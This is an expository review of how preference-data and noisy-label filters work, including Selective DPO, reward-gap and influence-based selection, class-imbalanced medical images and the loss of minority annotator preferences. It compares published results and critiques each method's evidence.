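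Dataset builders often filter their data before release, though not always using a model's loss. The exclusions from Anthropic's comparisons and HelpSteer2, described earlier, relied on information from the annotators. RewardBench drew pairs from several existing datasets and removed the incorrectly labelled ones by hand.

Skywork-Reward is a collection of 80,000 preference pairs produced by several rounds of selection and filtering. When Zhang and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on it, the model scored 83.9 percent on RewardBench, compared with 66.5 percent after training on HH-RLHF, which has twice as many pairs. Filtering can explain only part of that difference, because the two collections contain different prompts and responses, and Skywork-Reward's pairs were chosen to target particular skills and subjects.

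## Whether filters discard hard but correct preference pairs

A filter that drops high-loss pairs can remove pairs with swapped labels, near ties, and correctly labelled pairs that are too difficult for the model. Without true labels, nobody can measure how many correctly labelled pairs it removes, so the evidence is indirect. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed evidence in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*. They argue that difficult pairs are not necessarily errors, but that dropping them still improves the model.

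### Difficulty scored on unseen pairs

Gao and colleagues first defined difficulty by when a model learns a pair. During DPO training, they tracked the margins of 300 held-out pairs from UltraFeedback and recorded the step after which each margin stayed above 0.4. They repeated this in 40 runs, training four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on ten subsets of the training data each. The models learned the pairs in much the same order in every run, so a pair's difficulty depends little on the random seed or on which other pairs are in the training set.

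Checking every step takes a lot of compute, so the filter uses validation loss instead. Gao and colleagues randomly split the dataset in half, train one model on each half, and compute each pair's loss under the model trained on the other half. As in confident learning, no model scores a pair it was trained on. They repeat this three times and average each pair's losses. Within each of the four models, this average correlated at 0.92 to 0.93 with the average learning step.

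Even if models learn pairs in the same order in every run, the pairs they learn late may be mislabelled. If most of the data trains models to prefer accurate answers, their predictions will contradict a swapped label in every run. The mislabelled pair's loss will be as consistently high as the loss on a correctly labelled pair whose responses differ only subtly.

### What dropping difficult pairs gains

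Gao and colleagues then trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and on Argilla-dpo-mix-7k, a curated collection of about 7,000 pairs. They compared training on the pairs in random order, on the pairs sorted from easy to difficult, and on only the easiest pairs, shuffled (50 percent of UltraFeedback or 60 percent of Argilla). Difficult pairs lowered the win rate in every combination of model and dataset. The easy pairs worked about equally well sorted or shuffled, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the difficult ones.

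The resulting method, Selective DPO, trains on the easiest pairs in order of difficulty. The table compares ordinary DPO on all of UltraFeedback with Selective DPO on half of it. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard are sets of test prompts, and a language model judges each answer against one from a fixed GPT-4 model.

| Benchmark | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, win rate | 12.5% → 28.9% | 15.5% → 25.3% |
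| AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | 15.1% → 27.1% | 18.2% → 24.9% |
| Arena-Hard, win rate | 10.4% → 17.0% | 15.9% → 24.1% |

The "9–16%" gain the paper gives for the first row is in percentage points. In relative terms, the win rate rose by 131 percent for Mistral-7B and 63 percent for Llama-3-8B. Correcting for length reduces the gains to 12.0 and 6.7 points, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours longer responses.

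*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) later tested Selective DPO, using the published validation losses and GPT-4.1 as the judge, and found a less consistent benefit. With Llama-3-8B, the raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 16.8 to 30.4 percent, but the length-corrected rate fell from 9.4 to 8.9 percent. Win rates on Arena-Hard changed by less than a point. With an instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-8B, the raw win rate fell from 20.3 to 1.1 percent, which looks more like a failed training run than an effect of the data. Much of the original gain may therefore depend on answer length, the judge and the training settings.

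### Errors or difficult pairs

To test whether difficult pairs are mislabelled, Gao and colleagues sorted Argilla by validation loss and swapped the labels of the hardest 40 percent. If most of those labels had been wrong, the swap should have turned harmful pairs into useful ones, but Mistral-7B's win rate still declined when training reached those pairs. Changing the learning rate did not help. To test whether the model was forgetting the easy pairs, they also mixed random pairs into every batch, and this did not help either.

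The swap is a weak test because it reverses every label in the group. The hardest 40 percent of Argilla is about 2,800 pairs. If 30 percent of their labels were wrong, swapping them all would correct 840 and corrupt 1,960, raising the share of wrong labels from 30 to 70 percent. Swapping reduces errors only if more than half of the labels are wrong. The result is therefore evidence that the group is not mostly mislabelled, but hundreds of its labels could still be wrong.

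Gao and colleagues ran this test with one model on the cleaner dataset, but the gains of 9 to 16 points come from UltraFeedback. Difficult pairs did more harm in UltraFeedback, and they link this to known labelling errors in that dataset. Some of the 9-to-16-point gain may therefore come from removing wrong labels.

A more targeted test on UltraFeedback suggests that label errors do not fully explain the gain from selection. Gao and colleagues swapped only the labels that ArmoRM, a public reward model, identified as wrong. The raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 12.5 to 13.1 percent for Mistral-7B and from 15.5 to 15.9 percent for Llama-3-8B. If ArmoRM identifies most errors, correcting them accounts for very little of that gain. But ArmoRM may miss errors, and swapping labels does not fix poor prompts or pairs in which both responses are bad.

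The examples that Gao and colleagues print from Argilla show that high loss has more than one cause. They picked three pairs each from the easiest end of the ranking, the area around the 60th percentile, and the hardest end:

- Easiest: the rejected responses are written in a babyish voice, full of giggles and bounces, and the chosen ones answer plainly.
- Around the 60th percentile: the chosen responses have correct labels but require more skill. One prompt asks for the sum of 62,944,725 and 438,869,736,559,012, and another for a translation from Japanese into Filipino.
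- Hardest: some labels appear to be wrong. One prompt asks whether a sentence about paying for World Cup tickets follows from a text. The rejected response is "Yes", while the chosen one is a gushing paragraph that never picks an option.

The last pair looks like an easy pair with its labels swapped. A model that has learned to reject the babyish voice will give the pair a large negative margin. Nine examples cannot establish proportions, but they show why swapping the labels of the hardest 40 percent would fail, because it would reverse the correct arithmetic and translation pairs along with the errors. They also suggest that dropping the last few percent may remove mainly errors, while dropping 40 or 50 percent also removes correct pairs that demand skill.

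### Model capacity

Gao and colleagues argue that the harm comes from the model's limited capacity, because a model cannot learn distinctions that are too difficult for it and trying to learn them makes the model worse. To test this with three sizes of Qwen-2.5, they sorted the Argilla pairs by validation loss and found the share of the data at which the win rate peaked.

| Model size | Best share to keep | Share discarded |
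|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 63.7% | 36.3% |
| 7 billion parameters | 71.2% | 28.8% |
| 14 billion parameters | 81.3% | 18.7% |

A filter tuned on the 3-billion-parameter model would therefore discard pairs that the 14-billion-parameter model could use. Even if the filter discards every pair that the larger model should drop, these usable pairs make up 17.6 percent of the dataset, nearly half of what the filter discards.

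The trend may reflect better ranking as well as greater capacity. A larger model might place wrongly labeled pairs at the very end, so that a smaller cut removes them. A dataset with known swapped labels could separate the two explanations. Each best share is also only the peak of a curve fitted to ten runs on one small dataset, with a reward model as the judge. The experiment doesn't show whether the trend continues beyond 14 billion parameters.

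Models of different sizes nevertheless agree fairly well on which pairs are difficult. Gao and colleagues found that pairs easy for a small model are usually easy for a larger one. *Less is More* (2025) likewise reports a strong correlation between the DPO margins of Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. When Gao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on pairs ranked by 3-billion-parameter models, it still benefited, though slightly less than from its own ranking. A developer could save computation by ranking pairs with a small model, but should choose the cut-off with the model that will train on them.

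### Losses on mathematics

The experiments on flipping and capacity use the average win rate on AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts, with ArmoRM as the judge. An average can rise while the model gets worse at the skills that the discarded pairs taught. Gao and colleagues also tested their UltraFeedback models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with numerical answers:

| Model | Before preference training | DPO | Selective DPO |
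|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 40.7% | 30.4% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 50.6% | 54.8% | 48.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 81.4% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 41.9% | 44.4% | 43.7% |

Selective DPO scored below ordinary DPO with all four models, although the difference for Gemma is small enough to be due to chance. Gao and colleagues give two reasons for the large drop with Mistral-7B. The filter removes difficult pairs, many of which involve mathematics, and the resulting model often reaches the right answer but writes it conversationally instead of in the format the test requires.

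Keeping 60 percent of the pairs instead of 50 raised Mistral's math score from 14.5 to 28.6 percent, which recovered most of the loss relative to ordinary DPO. The 50 percent cut, which gave the best win rate, was therefore too strict for mathematics, at least for this model. Keeping 60 percent also gave a higher average over six benchmarks than ordinary DPO, 62.1 against 60.5 percent.

Pang and colleagues found no such collapse in 2026. With Llama-3-8B, Selective DPO and ordinary DPO both scored 52.5 percent on GSM8K. With Mistral-7B, Selective DPO scored 28.5 percent and ordinary DPO 30.5 percent. All their GSM8K scores are multiples of half a point, which suggests that they used only 200 problems. With so few problems, a two-point difference could easily be due to chance, but a 16-point drop should have been visible.

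### Selecting the smallest reward gaps

Some researchers recommend training on difficult pairs, which appears to contradict Selective DPO. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) keep the 10 percent of pairs with the smallest implicit reward gap, another name for the DPO margin. They compute the gap with a model that has already had preference training, then use the selected pairs to train a different model.

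The size of a DPO update depends on the margin m, because the gradient of the loss contains the factor σ(−m). This factor is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and about 0.02 at a margin of 4, so training on a pair that the model already ranks confidently barely changes the model.

On four datasets, Qi and colleagues trained reward models on the selected tenth, on a random tenth and on all the data. The table shows accuracy on two parts of RewardBench:

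| Data | Difficult chat: smallest gaps | Random | All | Reasoning: smallest gaps | Random | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 63.4% | 51.6% | 60.4% | 55.3% | 55.9% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Reward | 77.9% | 64.3% | 68.9% | 61.4% | 63.4% | 83.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 64.3% | 59.8% | 60.3% | 69.0% | 68.9% | 70.6% |
| RLHFlow | 71.0% | 69.4% | 71.3% | 69.9% | 75.6% | 77.2% |

Selection helped on difficult chat pairs but not on reasoning, where training on a random tenth of the data gave better results for three of the four datasets. With Skywork-Reward, selection left reasoning accuracy 22 points below that of the full dataset. A filter that favours difficult pairs can therefore also cause a model to lose a skill, and success on one difficult test is weak evidence of success on another. Selection raised overall accuracy 1.3 to 4.0 points above that of a random tenth, but beat the full dataset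 only on SHP.

For language models trained with DPO, the selected tenth raised the length-corrected win rate by 0.9 to 1.3 points over a random tenth. Qi and colleagues also report that Selective DPO did no better than random selection on this measure, but their comparison does not show which approach is better. They limited Selective DPO to 10 percent of the data, while Gao and colleagues kept 50 percent of UltraFeedback and found that keeping too little hurts. Qi and colleagues also describe Selective DPO as choosing pairs with large margins and low reward-model uncertainty, whereas the original ranks pairs by validation loss.

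### Selecting by influence

Loss and margin measure how well a model already fits a pair. Influence instead estimates whether training on the pair would help with other pairs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, a paper presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, approximate it as

influence(d) ≈ ∇L_val · ∇ℓ(d)

Here ∇ℓ(d) is the gradient of the loss on pair d, and ∇L_val is the average gradient on a separate validation set. If the two point in the same direction, an update that reduces the loss on d also reduces the validation loss. For DPO, this becomes

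influence(d) ∝ σ(−m) · ⟨v, g_chosen − g_rejected⟩

where each g is the gradient of a response's log probability and v is the average direction that improves the validation pairs.

In principle, this score can separate difficult pairs from wrong labels. Swapping the labels of a pair reverses the sign of g_chosen − g_rejected, so a pair that has positive influence when labeled correctly has negative influence when mislabeled. A correct pair about a skill that hardly appears in the validation set should have an influence near zero. But a correct pair that is an exception to a common pattern can have negative influence, as a wrong label would. For instance, if the longer response is better in most validation pairs, a pair in which the shorter one is rightly preferred may have negative influence.

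Zhang and colleagues tested two small models on 5,000 training pairs from UltraFeedback, which they divided into thirds by influence. Continued training on the lowest third raised the loss on unseen pairs and made their average margin negative. Training on the highest third reduced the loss at first but then raised it, as a few margins grew very large and many others shrank. Only the middle third steadily improved both loss and margin. They attribute the problem with the highest third to the validation set's imperfect labels, since the pairs that fit that set best may also fit its errors.

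The middle third by influence includes many easy pairs, not just moderately difficult ones. When a pair's margin m is already large, σ(−m) is close to zero, and so is the pair's influence.

Computing influence for the 5,000 pairs took about ten hours with a 1-billion-parameter model, so the practical method replaces it with two scores that together take five minutes to compute. The first is the DPO margin, and the second is the difference between a pair's loss under the current model and its loss under a copy trained on the validation set. The filter keeps pairs in the middle range of both scores, or 52 to 64 percent of the data.

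With DPO, this raised win rates against the starting model by an average of 7 to 12 points compared with training on all the data, depending on which of five models was trained. The paper's headline gain of 13.58 percent is a relative increase and also covers a second training method. These gains are not directly comparable with Selective DPO's, because those are measured against GPT-4's answers.

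Zhang and colleagues also trained on only the pairs that their filter had dropped. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's win rate against its starting model:

| Training pairs | UltraFeedback prompts | AlpacaEval prompts | Vicuna-Bench prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77.6% | 78.4% | 73.8% |
| Selected | 84.0% | 87.1% | 86.9% |
| Dropped | 64.3% | 61.2% | 62.8% |

Training on the dropped pairs still improved the model, which would be surprising if most of their labels were wrong. But the dropped pairs include some with very large margins as well as some with very small ones, so the improvement may come from the easy pairs with large margins.

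Different models selected different pairs, though models from the same family overlapped more than models from different families. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a pair can help one model and harm another. Qi and colleagues computed the gaps with each of three model families, and overall RewardBench accuracy stayed between 74.9 and 75.9 percent. These findings are compatible because two filters can choose partly different pairs and still produce equally good training sets.

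### Whether a negative gap counts as difficult

Qi and colleagues select the tenth of pairs with the smallest gaps, ranked by signed value, so a gap of −4 counts as smaller than a gap of 0. A negative gap means the scoring model prefers the rejected response. If the scoring model disagrees with more than 10 percent of the labels, which is common for reward models, every selected pair has a negative gap. The paper's argument about gradients assumes gaps are not negative, because a negative gap may indicate a reversed preference, but its selection rule does not exclude such pairs.

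Pairs with the smallest signed gaps also have the highest losses, so Qi and colleagues recommend keeping the kind of pair that Gao and colleagues recommend dropping first, even though both papers call these pairs difficult.

An experiment with SHP suggests that some pairs with the most negative gaps are bad. When Qi and colleagues kept 5 percent of the dataset instead of 10, accuracy on RewardBench fell from 70.6 to 62.8 percent. A shortage of data probably doesn't explain the drop, since 5 percent of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, and 6,100 pairs from UltraFeedback gave 73.3 percent.

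In *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) look for pairs on which a reward model sees a large difference and the language model does not yet. The obvious score is M − m, where M is the reward model's margin and m is the language model's DPO margin. In one of their examples, the reward model preferred an incorrect answer (M = 6.2), while the language model preferred the correct one (m = −5.5). The negative m raised the score to 11.7, nearly seven times the average, so a filter using this score would have rated a mislabeled pair as excellent training data.

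Their remedy is to use absolute values, |M| − |m|, which lowers the score to 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. They then used each score to select the top 10 percent of a dataset and asked GPT-4 to judge the selected pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the labels considerably more often when the selection used absolute values. With absolute values, a pair is considered worth learning when the model is undecided, and a strong contradiction between model and label is a warning sign. However, this also excludes pairs on which the language model is confidently wrong and the label is right.

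Suppose three pairs have DPO margins of 4, 0.2 and −4, and a reward model sees the same large difference in each. Their losses are 0.02, 0.60 and 4.02. The methods would treat them as follows:

| Method | Margin 4 | Margin 0.2 | Margin −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective DPO | Keep | Depends on the cut-off | Drop |
| Smallest signed gaps (Qi and colleagues) | Drop | Keep if there is room | Keep first |
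| Absolute values (Huang and colleagues) | Drop | Keep | Drop |
| Middle range (Zhang and colleagues) | Drop | Keep | Drop |

Three of the four methods drop the strongly negative pair. Zhang and colleagues compared the absolute-value score with their own method on two models, and both methods generally beat training on all the data. The evidence therefore favours dropping pairs whose labels strongly conflict with the model's scores, even though some of those pairs are correct. It gives much less reason to drop pairs whose two responses the model scores about equally.

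Different papers can also mean different pairs by "small-gap pair", because the gap depends on the model used to compute it. *Less is More* reports only a weak correlation between DPO margins and those of a separate reward model, and many pairs with large positive DPO margins have strongly negative reward-model margins.

### Small rating gaps and current practice

Pang and colleagues define a pair's difficulty by the gap between the ratings that the original annotator, usually a language model, gave its two responses. The higher-rated response is always the chosen one, so this gap is never negative. About half of the pairs in UltraFeedback have a gap below one point. When Pang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on 5,000 pairs from each of three difficulty levels, pairs with smaller gaps gave worse results.

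Many of these pairs are closer to ties than to hard questions with a right answer. Pang and colleagues ran DPO on 2,000 pairs whose two responses had identical ratings. The raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 10.2 percent before training to 6.3 percent when both responses were good and 7.6 percent when both were bad. Discarding such pairs loses no correct label, because the ratings don't favor either response.

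The text of the responses can still be useful. Pang and colleagues used DPO for pairs with larger gaps, then trained the model to imitate the chosen responses in the 7,387 pairs with gaps below 0.5. Compared with ordinary DPO, this raised Llama-3-8B's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 9.4 to 14.4 percent but lowered its win rate on Arena-Hard from 20.4 to 16.6 percent. The gain on AlpacaEval 2 doesn't show that the labels were right, because imitating the wrong response does little harm if the two are almost equally good.

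Developers already routinely drop pairs with small gaps. *Learning More from Less* (2026), a paper on training models to read charts, cites Gao and colleagues when it removes pairs in which an altered chart looks too much like the original. It calls these pairs "noisy hard", though a subtle alteration makes a pair difficult without making its label wrong.

The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes sampling four responses to each prompt from the model and having a language model rate their helpfulness from 1 to 10. The developers keep the best and worst responses as a pair only if their ratings differ by at least 2 and the best is rated above 6. The second condition removes prompts that the model cannot yet answer well, even when one response is clearly better than another. For example, a prompt whose responses are rated 6, 3, 2 and 1 is not used for preference training.

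## Rare classes, rare prompts and minority preferences

Some images are hard for a network only because it has seen few like them. When a class is rare, most of its correctly labelled images can have high losses, and a filter with a single cut-off can remove nearly all of them. Preference pairs have no classes in this sense, but some kinds of prompt are rare, and some annotators have preferences that few others share.

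### How one cut-off shrinks a rare class

A class that makes up 1 percent of the data supplies about 1 percent of the updates, so the network usually learns it later. Suppose a dataset has 950 correctly labelled images of a common class and 50 of a rare one. When selection begins, the cut-off keeps 95 percent of the common images but only 40 percent of the rare ones, or 20 images. The rare class's share of the training data falls from 5 to 2.2 percent. The network then learns it even more slowly, its losses stay high, and the next cut can remove more of it.

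Xia and colleagues tested filters on data in which five very rare classes made up about 1 percent of the examples. Across eight combinations of dataset and noise rate, those classes made up only 0.04 to 0.17 percent of what Co-teaching selected, and no more than 0.17 percent of what any of the four other existing filters selected.

### Medical images

Medical image datasets are often imbalanced, because most patients have common conditions. In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) built LNMBench, which compares ten noisy-label methods on seven such datasets. To create instance-dependent noise, they trained a network on correctly labelled images and gave each training image its own chance of an error, averaging 20 or 50 percent. They drew the wrong label according to the network's probabilities for the other classes, so a mislabelled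 image usually received the label of a class it resembled.

The table gives accuracy on new images, averaged over the last five epochs. Co-teaching knew the noise rate.

| Dataset | Ordinary, 20% noise | Co-teaching, 20% noise | Ordinary, 50% noise | Co-teaching, 50% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST (nearly balanced) | 86.00% | 90.49% | 56.54% | 86.54% |
| PathMNIST (made imbalanced) | 82.53% | 87.58% | 55.24% | 70.99% |
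| BloodMNIST (imbalanced) | 93.26% | 95.79% | 63.79% | 86.15% |
| OrganCMNIST (imbalanced) | 88.06% | 90.87% | 65.80% | 82.09% |
| DermaMNIST (imbalanced) | 79.97% | 73.08% | 55.43% | 65.65% |

DermaMNIST contains 10,015 photographs of skin lesions in seven classes. About two thirds show ordinary moles, while dermatofibromas (small benign growths) and vascular lesions each make up between 1 and 2 percent. With 20 percent label noise, Co-teaching finished almost seven points below ordinary training.

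Ma and colleagues found the reason by measuring the clean ratio and coverage in each class. Co-teaching kept almost every correctly labelled mole. Early in training, it discarded every correctly labelled dermatofibroma and vascular lesion because most of the mislabelled images had lower losses, and the network's accuracy on both classes was zero. In the other four classes, it kept most of the correct labels but also many wrong ones.

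Losing two classes that together make up less than 3 percent of the data barely changes overall coverage. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide. Co-teaching scored seven points lower than ordinary training overall but about the same on moles, so its accuracy on the other third of the test images must have been roughly 20 points lower on average. A network that called every lesion a mole would score about 67 percent, and DivideMix ended at 66.72 percent. With 50 percent noise, Co-teaching beat ordinary training by ten points overall but still scored no better than calling everything a mole, and it did worse than ordinary training in most classes other than moles.

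On PathMNIST, which has nine tissue classes with similar numbers of samples, Co-teaching beat ordinary training in every class at 20 percent label noise. Much of the gain came from avoiding memorisation of wrong labels late in training, since the two methods scored less than a point apart at their best epochs.

Ma and colleagues then removed images from PathMNIST until the smallest class had a hundredth as many as the largest. Co-teaching still gained five points overall, but its accuracy on the rare classes was lower than with ordinary training. A method called CDR, which limits memorisation without discarding any images, beat ordinary training in every class.

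Imbalance alone therefore does not determine whether selection helps. The altered PathMNIST is more imbalanced than DermaMNIST, where the largest class is about 58 times the size of the smallest. Skin lesions may be harder to tell apart. With 20 percent noise, ordinary training at its best epoch reached 81 percent on DermaMNIST and between 88 and 95 percent on the other four datasets.

Selection also did badly with real label errors. In DRTiD, a set of retina photographs, community health workers supplied the training labels and specialists supplied the correct ones. Co-teaching scored 38.25 percent there, compared with 46.36 percent for ordinary training, and failed completely on the two most severe stages of diabetic eye disease, when patients most need treatment. On Kaggle DR+, another retina dataset, it worked only for healthy eyes.

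### Selecting within each class

Selection can create imbalance even when all classes are the same size, because some are easier to learn than others. Karim, Rizve and colleagues (2022), in *UNICON*, ran DivideMix on CIFAR-10 with 90 percent label noise. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each class, but after the warm-up DivideMix selected 1,228 images from one class and 10 from another.

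Their remedy, uniform selection, works in three steps:

1. For each image, average the predictions of two networks and measure how far the result is from the given label. The measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 to 1.
2. Set a cut-off at the average divergence, or lower if the average is high, and find the share R of all images below it.
3. In each class, keep the share R of images with the lowest divergence.

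The whole dataset thus determines how much to keep, but selection compares each image only with others that have the same label. With 90 percent noise, UNICON reached 90.8 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 76.1 percent for DivideMix. UNICON also adds contrastive learning, so Karim and colleagues tested it without the balancing. Accuracy fell by about five points, to 85.5 percent. With 50 percent noise, balancing added only 1.3 points.

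Karim and colleagues warn that uniform selection may be too restrictive for extremely imbalanced datasets. They describe the rule both as keeping the same share of each class and as keeping the same number of images from each class, which are different rules when class sizes vary. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 images in ten classes and the selected share, R, is 40 percent. The equal-number rule sets a quota of 400 images per class, so a class with only 300 images is kept in full, including all its mislabeled images.

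Keeping the same share of every class is also a problem, because the rarest labels have the highest proportion of errors. Suppose a dataset has 7,000 images in seven classes, one with only 70 images, and 20 percent of the images in each class are mislabeled, with the errors spread evenly over the other six classes. Of the 70 rare images, 56 keep their correct label. Of the other 6,930 images, 1,386 are mislabeled, and a sixth of those, or 231, get the rare label. The rare label now appears on 287 images, and about four fifths of them are wrong. A filter that keeps 80 percent of every class would keep 230 of the 287, so even if it kept all 56 correct ones, its clean ratio for that class would be only 24 percent.

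The class-by-class method of Gui and colleagues addresses this by giving each label its own quota. If a share η of the examples with a given label are wrong, the method keeps at most

max{1 − (1 + b)η, (1 − b)(1 − η)}

of them, where b is a safety margin that they set to 0.2. For the rare label above, this comes to about 16 percent, or 45 images, slightly fewer than the 56 correct ones. A second rule limits the common classes so that the selected data stay close to the true class proportions. Both rules need information that developers seldom have, namely the noise rate for each label and the true size of each class. Counting the noisy labels would be misleading, since in this example the rare class would appear to be four times its real size.

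Ma and colleagues instead vary the confidence that an example needs in order to count as clean. Their thresholds depend on the logarithm of class size. If the largest class has 10,000 images and a threshold of 0.9, and the smallest has 100 images and a threshold of 0.5, a class of 1,000 images gets 0.7. (The formula as printed gives the smallest class the threshold meant for the largest, apparently by mistake.)

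With these thresholds, DISC, a method that selects some labels and corrects others, reached 57.18 percent accuracy on DRTiD, up from 45.22 percent. The warm-up and the loss function changed at the same time, so the thresholds may account for only part of the gain.

### What can be rare in preference data

The order of the two responses in a preference pair is arbitrary, so neither label can be a rare class and balancing the labels would achieve nothing.

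In preference and reward data, the imbalance is among kinds of prompt, languages, safety cases and groups of annotators. None of these appears in the label, so a developer who wants a separate cut-off for each group has to record the groups or infer them.

Suppose a reward model was trained on many English preference pairs and few Welsh ones. For correctly labelled pairs, its typical margin is 2 in English, which gives a loss of 0.13, and 0.3 in Welsh, which gives a loss of 0.55. A filter that drops pairs with a loss above 0.5 would keep the typical English pair and drop the typical Welsh one, although the model ranks both correctly. Separate cut-offs for the two languages would prevent this.

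Filtering may harm rare prompts less than rare image classes. A reward model that has learned from English pairs to prefer accurate answers may apply some of that preference to Welsh, whereas training on pictures of moles does little to help a network recognize dermatofibromas. But the harm can still be large. In the closest measured case, Gao and colleagues dropped difficult pairs before training, and some of the resulting models lost mathematical skill.

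*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compares the labels in several public DPO datasets with the scores of a reward model. The two conflict on a non-negligible share of pairs in most task categories. The paper takes this as support for filtering by reward, but a conflict does not show whether the label or the reward model is wrong, and which one is wrong could differ between creative writing and code.

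The same filter can also affect sources differently. *WorldPM* (2025) used a large reward model to score pairs of forum answers, dropped every pair in which the chosen answer scored lower, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the rest. Filtering the Quora pairs improved results on every benchmark, but filtering the StackExchange pairs produced a notable gain only on a test of objective correctness. The paper attributes the difference to StackExchange's stricter quality control, which would leave fewer errors to remove. Alternatively, the reward model may be less reliable on technical questions and discard more correct pairs there.

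### When one person in five disagrees

Separate cut-offs for different prompts do not protect people who disagree about the same prompt. Suppose 80 percent of people prefer a short answer to one kind of question and 20 percent prefer a long one. One randomly chosen person labels each pair of answers, and nobody makes a mistake.

A reward model that fits these labels gives the short answer a probability of 0.8, which corresponds to a margin of log 4, or 1.39. The loss is −log 0.8, or 0.22, on pairs with the majority label and −log 0.2, or 1.61, on pairs with the minority label. If the developer drops the 20 percent of pairs with the highest loss, every minority label disappears and all the remaining labels favour the short answer. A new reward model trained on them can then keep lowering its loss by widening the margin.

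Suppose instead that everyone prefers the short answer, but each label has a 20 percent chance of a random flip. The developer should now want to drop the pairs whose labels favour the long answer, because they are errors. Both datasets have the same distribution, with 80 percent of labels favouring the short answer and 20 percent the long one, so any filter that uses only the pairs and their labels must treat the two cases alike.

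More labels help only if the developer knows which ones came from the same person:

| Observation | Random flips | Difference in taste |
|---|---|---|
| A label favours the long answer | 20% | 20% |
| Two different people disagree about a pair | 32% | 32% |
| One person gives the same pair two different labels | 32% | 0% |
| A person who labels ten pairs always picks the short answer | 11% | 80% |
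| A person who labels ten pairs always picks the long answer | Almost never | 20% |

Extra labels from anonymous annotators show how much people disagree, but in this example they don't show why. A few labels from each identified annotator would show the cause.

Real annotators probably fall between the two columns. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looks for inconsistent ratings in PRISM, a dataset with 1,500 participants from 75 countries. It identifies 44 cases in which one person scored the same response to the same prompt at different times and gave scores 15 to 90 points apart. These cases show that a repeated label is also an imperfect record of taste, but they don't show how often people contradict themselves, because the search selected for large differences.

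Many datasets lose minority labels before any filter runs, because developers combine several annotators' labels by majority vote. With the 80 to 20 split, the minority label wins a vote of three random annotators 10 percent of the time and a vote of five 6 percent of the time. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier research finding that majority voting can under-represent sociodemographic groups and carry that bias into the trained model.

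Ordinary preference training can suppress the minority's choice even without a filter. If DPO fits the 80 to 20 labels exactly, it multiplies the odds of the short answer over the long one by 4^(1/β). With β at 0.1, a common setting, that is 4¹⁰, or about a million. Training usually stops well before that point, but it still shifts the odds toward the short answer. Filtering this data may therefore change the model's answers very little, but it deletes the evidence that people disagreed, which a developer would need to offer both kinds of answer or to ask users which they prefer.

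### Whether reward models notice disagreement

If reward models gave contested pairs small margins, developers could at least find those pairs and set them aside. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues tested whether this happens, using the pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 on which annotators had opposed preferences. They trained some reward models from Llama-3-8B on the combined label for each pair and others on every annotator's label separately.

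The reward models favoured one response almost as strongly when annotators sharply disagreed as when they agreed. For one model trained on HelpSteer2's combined scores, the average gap between the two responses was 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a preference, 1.34 when they held strong opposite preferences, and 0.86 when most called the pair a tie.

Zhang and colleagues then used a small gap as a signal of disagreement and measured its AUROC, the probability that the signal ranks a randomly chosen contested pair above a randomly chosen agreed one. Guessing gives 0.5. The ordinary reward models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. Two large public reward models scored 0.40 and 0.49 on MultiPref. Training on every annotator's label did not help.

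Dropping pairs with small margins is therefore a poor way to remove contested pairs. A filter that drops labels that conflict with the reward model would keep many contested pairs, but only those whose labels match the model's ranking.

A language model judge has a similar fault. On MultiPref, the judge that Zhang and colleagues tested picked a winner about as often in contested pairs (73.8 percent) as in agreed ones (73.1 percent), but less often in ties (42.6 percent).

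When annotators disagreed about whether the model should comply with a request or refuse it, the judge favoured compliance in 68 percent of cases and refusal in 18 percent. Among refusals, it favoured those that encouraged the user to seek professional help. If a developer used this judge to clean safety data, the filter would mostly remove labels from people who wanted a refusal. This is an inference, because Zhang and colleagues studied the judge as a way to evaluate models.

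Reward models can be designed to recognise some disagreement between annotators. Zhang and colleagues trained one that predicts a mean and a variance for each response instead of a single score. It treats a pair as contested when the means are close relative to the variances. On MultiPref, its AUROC for identifying contested pairs was 0.615, and it predicted preferences with 66.4 percent accuracy, compared with 66.3 percent for the single-score model. Another version, which predicts how annotators' ratings spread over the five-point scale, reached an AUROC of 0.648 on HelpSteer2. These models would still misjudge many pairs, but they need several annotators per pair only for training.

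### Filters that favour agreement

Some developers deliberately remove samples on which annotators disagree. The original public release of HelpSteer2 left out samples with high disagreement, which reduced it from about 12,000 pairs to about 10,000. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, removed 15 percent of its samples because the annotators could not reach a consensus.

Keeping only the pairs that annotators agree on is easier to defend in a benchmark, where each item should have a right answer. *Omni-Reward* also gives a written criterion for every comparison, and argues that this leaves less room for cultural or individual differences. But the annotators were a small group of PhD students, so their agreement is weak evidence that other people would agree. A benchmark of agreed pairs also cannot detect whether a filter has removed minority preferences from the training data.

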